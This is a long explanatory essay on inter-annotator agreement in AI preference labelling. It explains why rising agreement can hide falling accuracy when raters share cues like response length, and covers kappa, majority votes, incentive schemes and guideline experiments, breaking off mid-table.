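# Inter-annotator agreement and the evidence that a labelling protocol has improved

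## Preference labels, annotator agreement and why teams rely on it

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which different people, working separately, give the same item the same label. Computational linguists borrowed the idea in the 1990s from content analysis, a branch of social science in which coders sort texts into categories. In AI development, the items are often pairs of responses from a language model, and the label records which response the annotator prefers. Developers train models on these preference labels, so bad labels can make a model behave badly.

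Teams that distrust their labels usually change how they collect them, by rewriting the guidelines, hiring different annotators or adding a round of review. The most readily available measure of whether the change worked is annotator agreement before and after. A rise in agreement is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because annotators can also come to agree by making the same mistake.

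### From a choice between two answers to a reward model

In the basic task, an annotator (or rater) reads a prompt and two responses to it, then marks the better one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built one of the larger public collections of these judgements, with 40,476 comparisons. Three to five raters judged each pair independently. They chose from six grades, ranging from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", with no middle grade, or marked that neither response was valid. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. The team then averaged the three ratings that were closest together, but dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

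A labelling protocol is the set of decisions that determine how labels are produced, most of which can't be seen in the finished dataset. For this collection, it included the six grades, the rule for merging labels, entry requirements for raters (a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code), a ban on using language models, permission to search the web, and an instruction to consider whether code had enough comments. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, trace such decisions from task design to the final merging of labels and find that published studies leave many of them undocumented. Some are easy to overlook, such as how vendors train their raters. In the NVIDIA data, raters from one vendor mostly gave clear verdicts, while raters from another clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors may train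 people differently, though easier prompts could also explain the gap.

The labels then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use the score as a stand-in for human judgment when they train a language model to produce responses that people like. The usual way to learn scores from choices goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between the two scores:

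$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for Chinese by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over the labelled pairs, with an extra term that discourages very large scores. If the model scores the response that raters preferred two points above the other, $P$ is 0.88 and the pair adds only 0.13 to the loss. If it scores that response two points below, $P$ is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13, so training pushes the scores towards the raters' choice.

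This formula does not include the annotator's reason for choosing a response, so the reward model learns whatever features separate preferred responses from rejected ones. It can learn something about accuracy if the preferred responses are more accurate. But if they are mainly longer, it can lower its loss by scoring longer responses higher, and the language model trained against it will become wordier.

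### Superficial cues

Two responses answer the question "Was 1900 a leap year?" Response A is three paragraphs long, under a bold heading. It states without hedging that every year divisible by four is a leap year, calculates that 1900 divided by 4 is exactly 475, and concludes that February 1900 had 29 days. Response B reads: "No. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400."

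B is right, but A shows its working, its arithmetic is correct, and it looks as if more effort went into it. A rater who knows the rule or looks it up picks B, but one with forty more pairs to get through may well pick A. Length, formatting and a confident tone are superficial cues, which are easily seen features that a rater may use instead of judging the substance. Two raters who rely on the same cue will agree about this pair and both be wrong.

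There is decent evidence that such cues matter in real ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality and helpfulness, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Nobody asked them about length, formatting or refusal language. Yet among responses to the same prompt, those features were associated with the ratings at least as closely as text measures the researchers had designed to match the stated qualities. The measures themselves may partly explain this, since factuality is hard to compute from text. Still, people who cared about a quality tended to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it.

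A correlation between length and preference could arise because longer answers are sometimes better. Medical answers allow a sharper test, because graders can score their safety separately. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences with these scores and found that winning responses were systematically longer but tended to score lower on safety-critical measures. Wen and colleagues found that their raters leaned towards the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and towards the shorter one when it was very large, though they describe neither tendency as very pronounced. On public comparison sites such as the one the French government runs, voters who do not read both answers carefully may go by features such as length, tone and formatting, according to *compar:IA* (2026). The site's operators offer this as a caution and did not measure the effect.

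### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters chose the same label. Here are two raters' choices on 100 pairs of responses.

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.75. That sounds respectable until one remembers that two people tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, Cohen's kappa:

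$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is chance agreement, the rate at which the raters would match if each chose A at their own overall rate but ignored the items. Rater 1 chooses A 60% of the time and rater 2 chooses it 55% of the time. By chance, they would both choose A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the pairs and both choose B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 of them, so $p_e$ is 0.51. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49, so the raters' agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters agree as often as they would by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

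In kappa, "chance" agreement means the matches that would occur if the raters ignored the items. Two raters who both pick the longer response are responding to the items, so their matches count as agreement beyond chance.

Kappa also depends heavily on how evenly the labels are distributed. If the 25 disagreements in the table stayed the same but the raters agreed on A for 70 pairs and on B for only 5, observed agreement would still be 0.75. Chance agreement would rise to 0.71, because both raters would now choose A most of the time, and kappa would drop to about 0.14. In an extreme case, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations for the benchmark *PairPref* (2026). One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was exactly zero.

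This kind of skew matters less for plain comparisons, where a team can shuffle which response appears as A. If both raters then choose A about half the time, chance agreement is near 0.5 and kappa is close to 2p − 1, where p is the observed agreement. Skew matters more for yes-or-no questions such as "does this response contain an error?", where most answers may be "no". If a team changes its protocol and its mix of items at the same time, kappa can change even if the raters judge exactly as they did before.

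Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, 0.25 in the table. $D_e$ is the expected disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels. The pool holds 115 As and 85 Bs, so $D_e$ is 2 × 115 × 85 / (200 × 199), or about 0.491, and alpha is 0.49. For two raters and two labels, alpha hardly differs from kappa. Its advantage is that it can handle any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales. Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to more than two raters, and weighted versions of Cohen's kappa count large disagreements on a graded scale more heavily than small ones. With the common quadratic weights, a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1.

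Researchers have proposed several standards for judging whether agreement is high enough. Landis and Koch suggested verbal labels for agreement scores in 1977, under which 0.49 is "moderate". Krippendorff treated an alpha below 0.667 as a sign of unreliable labels and came to prefer 0.9 as the standard. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) review these thresholds in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* and conclude that they are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation.

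### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what its users want to measure. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from schools. Suppose observers are told to record pupils' engagement by counting raised hands. Hands are easy to count, so the observers will agree almost perfectly, but they will miss every pupil who is following closely and saying nothing. The count is highly reliable but a poor measure of engagement, and adding more observers would not change that.

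Agreement between raters is evidence about only one kind of reliability. Another kind is whether the same person gives the same answer twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want AI systems to use stored information about them, asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Because consistency was so low in the "slightly better" cases, the researchers tested their models only on the clearer ones.

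These numbers are rough because they come from ten people, but they bear on how much agreement to expect between raters. If each rater answers each item by drawing independently from their own stable leanings, raters cannot agree with each other more, on average, than they agree with themselves. Very high agreement on a task where people's answers change from day to day therefore needs an explanation, perhaps that hard items were removed or that the raters discussed their answers. Few projects could compare the two kinds of agreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported asking annotators to repeat their own work.

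### How far practice rests on agreement

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, mostly from the main computational linguistics conferences. People had labelled or written the data in 298 of them. Of these, 52% reported some measure of agreement. Only 18% estimated an error rate by having someone inspect a sample of finished labels and count the wrong ones, and 9% used control questions with known answers. Agreement was also the figure most papers gave to demonstrate quality after the labelling was finished.

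About half of the reports of agreement gave the number with no interpretation. Another 27% attached a loose word such as "high" or "substantial", and the survey found values below 0.3 that papers had described as reasonable. Only 5% compared their figure with earlier studies. The survey draws on a list of datasets from November 2022, so it mostly predates the boom in preference data. One of its authors labelled all the papers alone, so it has no agreement figure of its own. The authors relied on repeated checking instead, which is defensible, since agreement is one tool among several.

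Some researchers rely on annotator agreement despite knowing its limits. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026, and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, nine of them as managers. Seven of the ten described calculating agreement between raters, and four described checking labels against reference answers. Several said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but they pursued it anyway because they felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept their data as valid. One described a "gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. The interviews covered only ten North American researchers, and people who label full-time for AI companies might describe other pressures.

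One of those interviewees described how the pressure for agreement changed a team's protocol for coding gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Interruptions kept breaking up the testimony, and the coders could not tell whether to count a single exchange once or three times. The team decided to code larger stretches of text to raise agreement. Three repetitions of a stereotype then counted as one, although the interviewee pointed out that listeners take more from something they hear five times than from something they hear once. The change made the labels more reliable but discarded some of the information the team wanted.

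Teams building recent preference datasets rely on agreement in a similar way. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, a test set for reward models on legal tasks. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, automatic scoring ranked the candidate responses against it, and a person checked every resulting pair. The team kept only the pairs where the person agreed with the automatic score. A double-blind check on 5% of the pairs then found 79.2% agreement between people. The team presents this figure, and a similar one for agreement between people and the automatic labels, as "verifying the effectiveness" of the rubric scheme.

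It is hard to see how the figure could verify that, because there was no comparison group of raters working without the rubric. Five per cent of 1,331 pairs is about 67, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, and agreement ranged from 64.7% on legal analysis to 96.2% on legal writing. The figure is also percent agreement, with no correction for chance. The preferred responses were a third longer than the rejected ones on average, so some of the matches might reflect a shared taste for length, or they might reflect quality, since a fuller legal argument is often better.

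The *CHEEMS* project required two annotators, working independently, to reach 90% agreement before their labels could pass. They used the guidelines to discuss disagreements and escalated any they could not resolve. Wen and colleagues also let annotators look up facts and had two further teams each re-check 30% of the labels. The agreement requirement itself can only detect differences between annotators, so if the guidelines lead both to the same wrong choice, the label passes this check.

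*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 and calls it strong reliability. Wang and colleagues credit careful recruitment, quality control, and the filtering that removed outlying ratings and contested pairs. The filtering alone would have raised the figure, because removing the rating that disagrees most increases agreement whether that annotator was careless or was the only one to spot an error. Similarly, *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video generation project, repeated its calibration rounds until agreement levelled off and reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68.

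*HelpSteer2* (2024), a forerunner of the NVIDIA collection, comes closest of these cases to a plain before-and-after claim. Kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor put every annotation through automatic checks and at least two human reviews. The reviewers may have corrected many mistakes, or they may have brought the ratings into line with a house view of what "helpful" means. Kappa would rise in either case, so telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the ratings.

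Teams still have good reasons to rely on agreement. It is easy to measure, since a team needs only a second label on some of its items and a few lines of code. Probably the most important reason is that it doesn't require a known answer. As Harvey and colleagues point out, if the true label were available for every item, there would be nothing to annotate. Asking experts for the answers is expensive and slow, and they would disagree on many prompts too.

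Low agreement also helps teams find problems in their labels and guidelines. If a pair has one right answer and two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The items raters disagree on often help teams find a vague sentence in the guidelines. Klie and colleagues summarise the standard view in measurement theory that a reliable process is necessary but not sufficient for high-quality labels. They also allow that people can disagree on subjective questions without anyone being wrong.

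Agreement and accuracy sometimes rise together. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025), which is largely critical of relying on agreement, describes two experiments by Henkel and Hills on grading pupils' reading. When graders compared two short answers with each other instead of placing each one in a category, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.66 to 0.80 and accuracy improved by 13%. For that task, a team watching only alpha would have drawn the right conclusion. Henkel and Hills could confirm this because they measured accuracy separately, which most annotation projects can't easily do.

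## How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

In Henkel and Hills's reading experiments, graders became more consistent and more accurate at the same time. Simple probability suggests that this should be the normal case. Suppose two raters compare the same two responses, one of which really is better, and each rater picks the better one with probability $p$. Suppose also that one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. They agree when both are right, which has probability $p^2$, and when both are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. Their expected agreement is therefore

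$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Raters who are right 70% of the time agree on 58% of items. At 80% accuracy they agree on 68%, and at 90% on 82%. As long as $p$ is above one half, agreement rises with accuracy, and a team can run the formula backwards: if two equally good raters agree on 82% of items, each is right about 90% of the time. (Raters who were right only 10% of the time would agree just as often, which is why the argument needs $p$ to be above one half.)

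### Independent errors

The weak point is the claim that the raters' mistakes are unrelated, which statisticians call independence given the truth. This means that once the right answer is fixed, knowing that rater 1 got it wrong doesn't help predict whether rater 2 did too.

This assumption fails for the leap-year question. The long answer with the confident arithmetic misleads both raters for the same reason, so if one falls for it, the other probably does too. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can also agree on a wrong label when they misinterpret the concept, share a flawed assumption, or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

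Independence between annotators lets a team estimate their accuracy without knowing the right answers. The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to know how often each of several clinicians erred when nobody knew the correct assessment. Their procedure first treats the majority label as the truth and calculates each rater's error rates against it. It then calculates how probable each label is for every item, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates. It uses these probabilities to recalculate the error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilise.

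A simplified version shows why this can work. If raters 1 and 2 have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the same for both labels, and err independently, their agreement $A_{12}$ satisfies

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1).$$

Three raters give three such equations with three unknown accuracies. If all the raters are better than chance, the equations have a single solution, such as

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

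Suppose raters 1 and 2 always pick the longer response, which is the better one on 60% of items. Rater 3 reads carefully, is right on 75% of items, and makes mistakes unrelated to length. Raters 1 and 2 always agree. Rater 3 agrees with each of them on 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 55% of items. Putting 1, 0.55 and 0.55 into the equations gives estimated accuracies of 100% for raters 1 and 2 and 55% for rater 3.

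The method wrongly ranks the careful rater last, estimating their accuracy as barely better than a coin toss, and would settle every disputed item in favour of the other two. More items wouldn't help, because these wrong estimates fit the agreement data perfectly.

### What agreement proves without independence

Agreement still proves something if the errors can be related in any way at all. Take two raters, two possible labels and one right answer. On an item where the raters disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy there is one half. On an item where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, and the labels give no clue which. The worst case is that they are wrong every time they agree, and the best case is that they are right every time. Their average accuracy must therefore satisfy

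$$\frac{1-A}{2} \;\le\; \frac{p_1+p_2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{1+A}{2}.$$

When agreement is 75%, average accuracy can be anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5%. If agreement rises to 90%, the range widens to between 5% and 95%, so higher agreement also allows lower accuracy.

Agreement sets a useful ceiling on accuracy. If two raters agree on 60% of items, their average accuracy can't exceed 80%, though a vote among many raters can do better. Agreement also sets a floor, but it is nearly useless because it falls towards zero as agreement improves.

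Agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions even when raters make far fewer errors than the 95% at the bottom of the range. That extreme is only of mathematical interest, since nobody hires raters who are wrong that often.

### A model of a shared cue

Suppose that on each item a rater follows a superficial cue, say by picking the longer response, with probability $q$. Otherwise the rater judges the substance and is right 75% of the time. Each rater decides separately whether to follow the cue, and their mistakes about substance are independent. The cue points to the better response on 60% of items. A rater's accuracy is then

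$$0.60\,q + 0.75\,(1-q).$$

With light reliance on the cue, $q = 0.2$, this is 0.12 + 0.60 = 72%. With heavy reliance, $q = 0.8$, it is 0.48 + 0.15 = 63%.

To get agreement, it helps to treat two kinds of item separately. Where the cue is right, a rater is correct either by following it or by judging the substance well, with probability $a = q + 0.75(1-q)$. Where the cue is wrong, only good judgment helps, so the probability is $b = 0.75(1-q)$. Within each kind of item the raters do err independently, so the earlier formula applies:

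$$A = 0.6\,[a^2 + (1-a)^2] + 0.4\,[b^2 + (1-b)^2].$$

At $q = 0.2$, $a$ is 0.80 and $b$ is 0.60. The raters agree on 68% of the items where the cue is right and 52% of those where it is wrong, for a weighted average of 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.52 ≈ 62%. At $q = 0.8$, $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.15. Agreement rises to 90.5% where the cue is right and 74.5% where it is wrong, for a weighted average of 84%.

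If the team shuffles the order of the responses, kappa is $2A - 1$, which is 0.23 for light reliance and 0.68 for heavy reliance. Correcting for chance therefore does not remove the misleading rise.

Most of the extra agreement at $q = 0.8$ comes from shared mistakes. Both raters are wrong on 9% of all items when they rely lightly on the cue and on 29% when they rely on it heavily. If a team keeps only the items on which raters agree, 86% of the labels it keeps are right under light reliance, but only 65% are right under heavy reliance.

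The example also works in reverse. A team's raters start at $q = 0.8$, and a protocol that makes them check facts before choosing lowers $q$ to 0.2. Accuracy rises by nine percentage points, but agreement drops from 84% to 62%, and kappa falls from "substantial" to "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale. A manager who looks only at kappa would probably cancel the protocol and might blame the raters for carelessness.

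These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the cue were right on 80% of items, following it would be more accurate than the raters' own judgment. Moving from $q = 0.2$ to $q = 0.8$ would then raise accuracy from 76% to 79%, and agreement would rise too. A team that sees only the agreement figures can't tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

A team that assumed independence would also overestimate accuracy in the two original cases. It would infer 74% from 62% agreement, close to the true 72%, but 91% from 84% agreement, when the true accuracy is 63%.

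### Majority votes under shared bias

Teams often collect several labels per item and keep the majority label. Harvey and colleagues note that some then treat it as a "silver label", a stand-in for the truth. If raters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

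When raters share a cue, the accuracy of their majority vote tends to 100% as the group grows only if each rater is right more than half the time both on items where the cue is right and on items where it is wrong. At $q = 0.2$ this condition holds, because raters are right 80% of the time where the cue is right and 60% where it is wrong. At $q = 0.8$ it fails, because raters are right only 15% of the time where the cue is wrong. The majority vote of a large group is then wrong on practically all of those items and right on the rest, so its accuracy tends to 60%, the share of items where the cue is right.

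| Reliance on the cue ($q$) | One rater's accuracy | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of a majority of three | Accuracy of a majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 84% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 61.6% | 0.23 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% | 0.36 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 84.1% | 0.68 | 62% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |

At $q = 0.8$, a majority vote of three raters produces slightly less accurate labels than a single rater does, 62% against 63%. The vote overrides occasional good judgments as well as occasional slips, so the final labels follow the cue more closely.

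The switch between the two outcomes happens at $q = 1/3$, where raters are right exactly half the time when the cue is wrong. Agreement at that point is about 63%, almost the same as with no cue-following. As $q$ rises from 0, agreement dips slightly before it climbs, so reducing $q$ from 0.2 to 0 would raise agreement by about one point. A team couldn't tell from the agreement figure whether its $q$ is above or below 1/3.

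Rules that discard the outlying rating have the same problem. When three raters split two to one at $q = 0.2$, the lone dissenter is right 30% of the time, so siding with the other two is sensible. At $q = 0.8$ the dissenter is right 56% of the time, so a filter that removes the rating furthest from the others, like the one NVIDIA's team used for its preference data, would discard the better label more often than not.

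### Random noise and systematic error

In the shared-cue model, raters make the same mistake on the same items. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested the related question of whether the agreement figure can at least show what kind of mistakes raters make when they disagree. They used simulated data, which let them compare a trained model with the truth as well as with the raters' labels.

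They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five true labels. Then they corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored each test twice, against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and against the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, with kappas from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label.

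When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network performed well even at very low kappas, because random errors contain no pattern for it to learn. It was more accurate than its score suggested, since some of the answers counted as errors were correct and the coders had mislabelled those items.

The result changed when the coders overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels contained the same mistake, repeating it counted as correct. When kappa fell below a certain threshold, the network's measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. The threshold was about 0.55 when the relationship between feature and label was very strong. For moderate and strong relationships it was between 0.67 and 0.8, a range that researchers usually tolerate, and for a weak one it could be above 0.8. A reward model's measured accuracy can be too high for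 the same reason if its test labels come from raters who share its bias.

In this simulation, kappa was lower when overuse was heavier, so it isn't an example of shared bias raising agreement. But it does show that the same kappa can accompany either harmless noise or a pattern that corrupts the trained model. The familiar cut-off of 0.8 doesn't protect against this. According to Reidsma and Carletta, the cut-off comes from a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about correlating hand-coded variables, and he required that the disagreement be random. The cut-off is still used without that condition. Thomas and colleagues complain that studies of AI in education still use a single coefficient as a "gatekeeper" to the truth.

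Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether their labels are still related. If one coder keeps marking rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions and the other doesn't, the test will show a relationship. The check is easy and worth running, but it can't detect a bias that both coders share completely, because they agree on the affected items and the test excludes those.

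### The attenuation paradox

Psychologists who design tests met a version of this problem decades earlier. They normally assume that a more reliable test is more valid, or at least no less valid. In 1954 Jane Loevinger pointed out that a more reliable test can be less valid, and she named this the attenuation paradox. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, credits Harold Gulliksen with discovering it in 1945 and Ledyard Tucker with analysing it most clearly in 1946.

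Past a certain point, making questions more reliable can make a test less valid. If a test had ten equally difficult and perfectly reliable questions, a pupil who could answer one could answer all ten, so every pupil would score either zero or ten. The test would split the class into two groups without showing who was stronger within each. With some luck in each answer, an excellent pupil might score nine and a fairly good one six, so the scores would follow ability more closely.

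The same thing can happen with preference labels. If raters are a little inconsistent, a slightly better response might win 60% of its comparisons and a much better one 95%. The Bradley–Terry formula turns those shares into score gaps of about 0.4 and 2.9. If the raters became perfectly consistent, each response would win all its comparisons, and the labels would no longer show which gap was bigger. The team that merged repeated courtroom stereotypes into a single code lost information in a similar way.

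It is less clear how much the paradox matters in practice. Lord's *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954) replied that Loevinger's argument used the wrong kind of correlation. With a suitable one, the paradox still appeared, but over a smaller range, and Lord thought it easy to exaggerate how often it occurs in real tests. Tucker accepted the mathematics but still preferred to err on the side of reliability. Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* quotes Tucker's advice that "it is safer for the reliabilities to be too high". That seems reasonable for school tests, where low reliability is the more common problem. The paradox also involves no shared bias. It is relevant to annotation mainly as a counterexample, because it shows that reliability can rise while validity falls even when every question measures the right thing.

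### Pressure to match other raters

A protocol can also give raters a reason to agree, for example by sending their work back when it differs from a colleague's. *Agreement and Alignment in Binary Rating Tasks* (Gianeselli, 2026) models the effect of this incentive using signal detection theory, psychologists' standard account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

Suppose raters must decide whether a response contains an error. Responses with errors seem more suspicious on average than those without, but the two groups overlap, so each rater needs a threshold of suspicion above which to answer "yes". In Gianeselli's simulations, raters chose their thresholds by weighing expected accuracy against an incentive to match the rest of the panel. They kept adjusting their thresholds in response to one another until nobody could gain by changing.

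As the incentive to match grew, the raters' thresholds moved much closer to a common value. Kappa also rose, but only within a fairly narrow range, so it reflected little of the change in the raters' behaviour. When Gianeselli held the incentive fixed and varied the share of items for which "yes" was correct, kappa changed substantially while the spread of thresholds stayed the same, because kappa depends on how evenly the labels are distributed.

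Gianeselli measures the convergence of thresholds with an index,

$$\mathrm{SCI} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{s_t^2}{V_{\text{ref}}}\right),$$

where $s_t^2$ is the variance of the raters' thresholds and $V_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference variance that the analyst can set. An index of 1 means that all the thresholds are identical. Gianeselli (2026), in *Strategic Convergence Index for Inter-Rater Reliability*, the manual for software that calculates it, includes an example with an index of 1 and a kappa of only 0.5, and warns that a high index does not imply accuracy. The choice of reference matters as well: in another example the same ratings score 0.857 or 0.984 depending on it.

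A larger practical limitation of the index is that the team needs to know the right answers, because it estimates a rater's threshold from the share of real errors the rater caught and the share of false alarms. A team that has the right answers can measure accuracy directly. The model is more useful as a warning that pressure to agree can affect how raters decide while barely changing kappa.

### Paying raters to agree

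The pressure is explicit in peer prediction, a family of schemes designed by economists that pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's. Like agreement statistics, these schemes are attractive because nobody needs to know the right answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, examined whether such schemes can get people to make an effort, using students grading one another's essays as their main example.

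The simplest payment scheme rewards raters for matching each other. Suppose the raters from the cue model earn \$1 for each label that matches a randomly chosen colleague's. If they all judge the substance, with 75% accuracy, they match 62.5% of the time and earn an average of about 63 cents an item for fairly hard work. If they all pick the longer response, they match every time and earn the full dollar with little effort. They can do this without arranging it beforehand, because they can all see which response is longer.

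Each arrangement also tends to sustain itself, but the lazy one is much more stable. A rater who judges carefully while colleagues follow length matches them only 55% of the time, and so loses 45 cents an item and spends more effort. A rater who follows length while colleagues judge carefully also matches them 55% of the time, but loses only 7.5 cents. If avoiding the effort of careful reading is worth more than 7.5 cents an item to raters, they will stop reading carefully.

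More sophisticated schemes subtract the matches expected by chance, much as kappa does. This stops raters from answering "A" every time, but not from always choosing the longer response, which is sometimes A and sometimes B. In the example, subtracting chance leaves 50 cents for choosing the longer response and 12.5 cents for careful work, so choosing by length now pays four times as much.

Gao and colleagues proved that this is a general problem for schemes that use only the raters' reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. Such a scheme can't distinguish the signal it is meant to collect, the quality of the essay, from any other signal the raters share, such as its length or the number of grammatical mistakes. For every scheme of this kind, there are situations in which honest effort is not the best arrangement for everyone. If judging quality takes effort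 and the other signal takes none, there are situations in which every rater would be better off using the easier signal. The proof of this second result supposes that the easier signal follows exactly the same statistical pattern as quality. Raters then earn the same reward for reporting either signal, so they are better off with the one that takes no effort.

The theorems prove that such situations exist, not that raters always end up in them. In the experiments the paper cites, people reported truthfully in some studies and colluded on uninformative answers in another. The model also leaves out many people's desire to do the job properly. Still, the conditions for these situations are common in annotation, where length is visible at a glance and careful checking is slow. A rule like the 90% agreement requirement in the *CHEEMS* project creates some of the same incentive, even though nobody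 is paid per match.

Gao and colleagues' remedy is the spot check. With some probability, a trusted evaluator also judges the item, and the rater's pay depends on matching the evaluator. Otherwise the rater receives a flat amount, whatever the other raters answered. Careful work then pays if

$$\text{probability of a check} \times \text{extra expected pay when checked} > \text{cost of the effort}.$$

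Suppose a checked rater earns \$1 for matching an evaluator who is always right. Careful judgment raises the chance of a match from 60% to 75%, which is worth 15 cents per checked item. If the effort costs 3 cents per item, the team has to check just over 20% of items to make careful work each rater's best choice, regardless of what the others do.

Also paying for matches on the unchecked items can increase the number of checks a team needs. In the example, a rater whose colleagues follow length stands to lose 45 cents on every unchecked item by working carefully, and the team would have to check more than 80% of items to make up for it. Gao and colleagues showed that, under fairly natural conditions, every general-purpose peer-prediction scheme they knew of needs at least as many checks as flat pay does to make honest effort the most rewarding arrangement. Two of them had earlier helped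 introduce a flat-pay grading system of this kind, and report that it worked well over three years of a large class.

All of this assumes that the trusted evaluators are unbiased, even if they are noisy. If the teaching assistants also favour long essays, the spot checks will reward students for giving those essays higher grades.

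## Experiments with stricter guidelines, checklists and selected raters

A few studies changed a labelling protocol and measured both the change in agreement and something else, such as whether another team or a group of experts would give the same labels. Most concern summaries and chatbot replies from older language models, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of current models.

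### Guidelines written by separate teams

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia et al., 2023) examined what happens when several teams each try to raise agreement on the same data. Twelve of the paper's authors formed six pairs and scored chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on how appropriate, informative and humanlike they were, with a one-line definition of each quality. The two members of each pair labelled batches of 50 replies separately and met for half an hour between batches to settle difficult cases. Each pair then wrote a guideline for other people to follow. The title compares this process to common law, where each country's courts build up their own precedents.

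Pairs 1 and 2 had to reach an average kappa of 0.7 before they could start the next batch. If they fell short, they discussed their differences and relabelled the same 50 replies in a new order. Both pairs passed their second batch on the second attempt. The other four pairs received new replies after every discussion, and none of them reached 0.7 in five rounds. Agreement in pairs 1 and 2 also dropped when they moved from the first batch to the second, so some of their earlier improvement was probably specific to the replies they had just discussed.

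On all three qualities, members of pairs 1 and 2 agreed more with their own partner than with the other pair. The gap was smallest for appropriateness, which everyone took to mean roughly whether the reply made sense in the conversation. For information, the pairs had invented different rules. Pair 1 scored how specific a reply was, while pair 2 gave the top score only to replies that covered the question, contained valid information and ran to at least four sentences. Pair 2's guideline therefore included a superficial cue, length.

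The other pairs split in a similar way. Pairs 3 and 6 counted the new information in the reply alone, while pairs 4 and 5 also considered the conversation before it. In the fourth round, one member of pair 5 had kappas for information of only 0.01 to 0.09 with the four members of pairs 3 and 6, but 0.39 with a member of pair 4. The choice of rule could change which chatbot looked best. GPT-3 ranked first for information in pair 4's ratings but ninth in pair 6's, out of ten sources of replies that included the original human conversations.

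Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They kept only workers whose average kappa with the researchers was above 0.7 in a trial, and had them label the same 400 replies.

| Kappa between crowd workers | Appropriateness | Information | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
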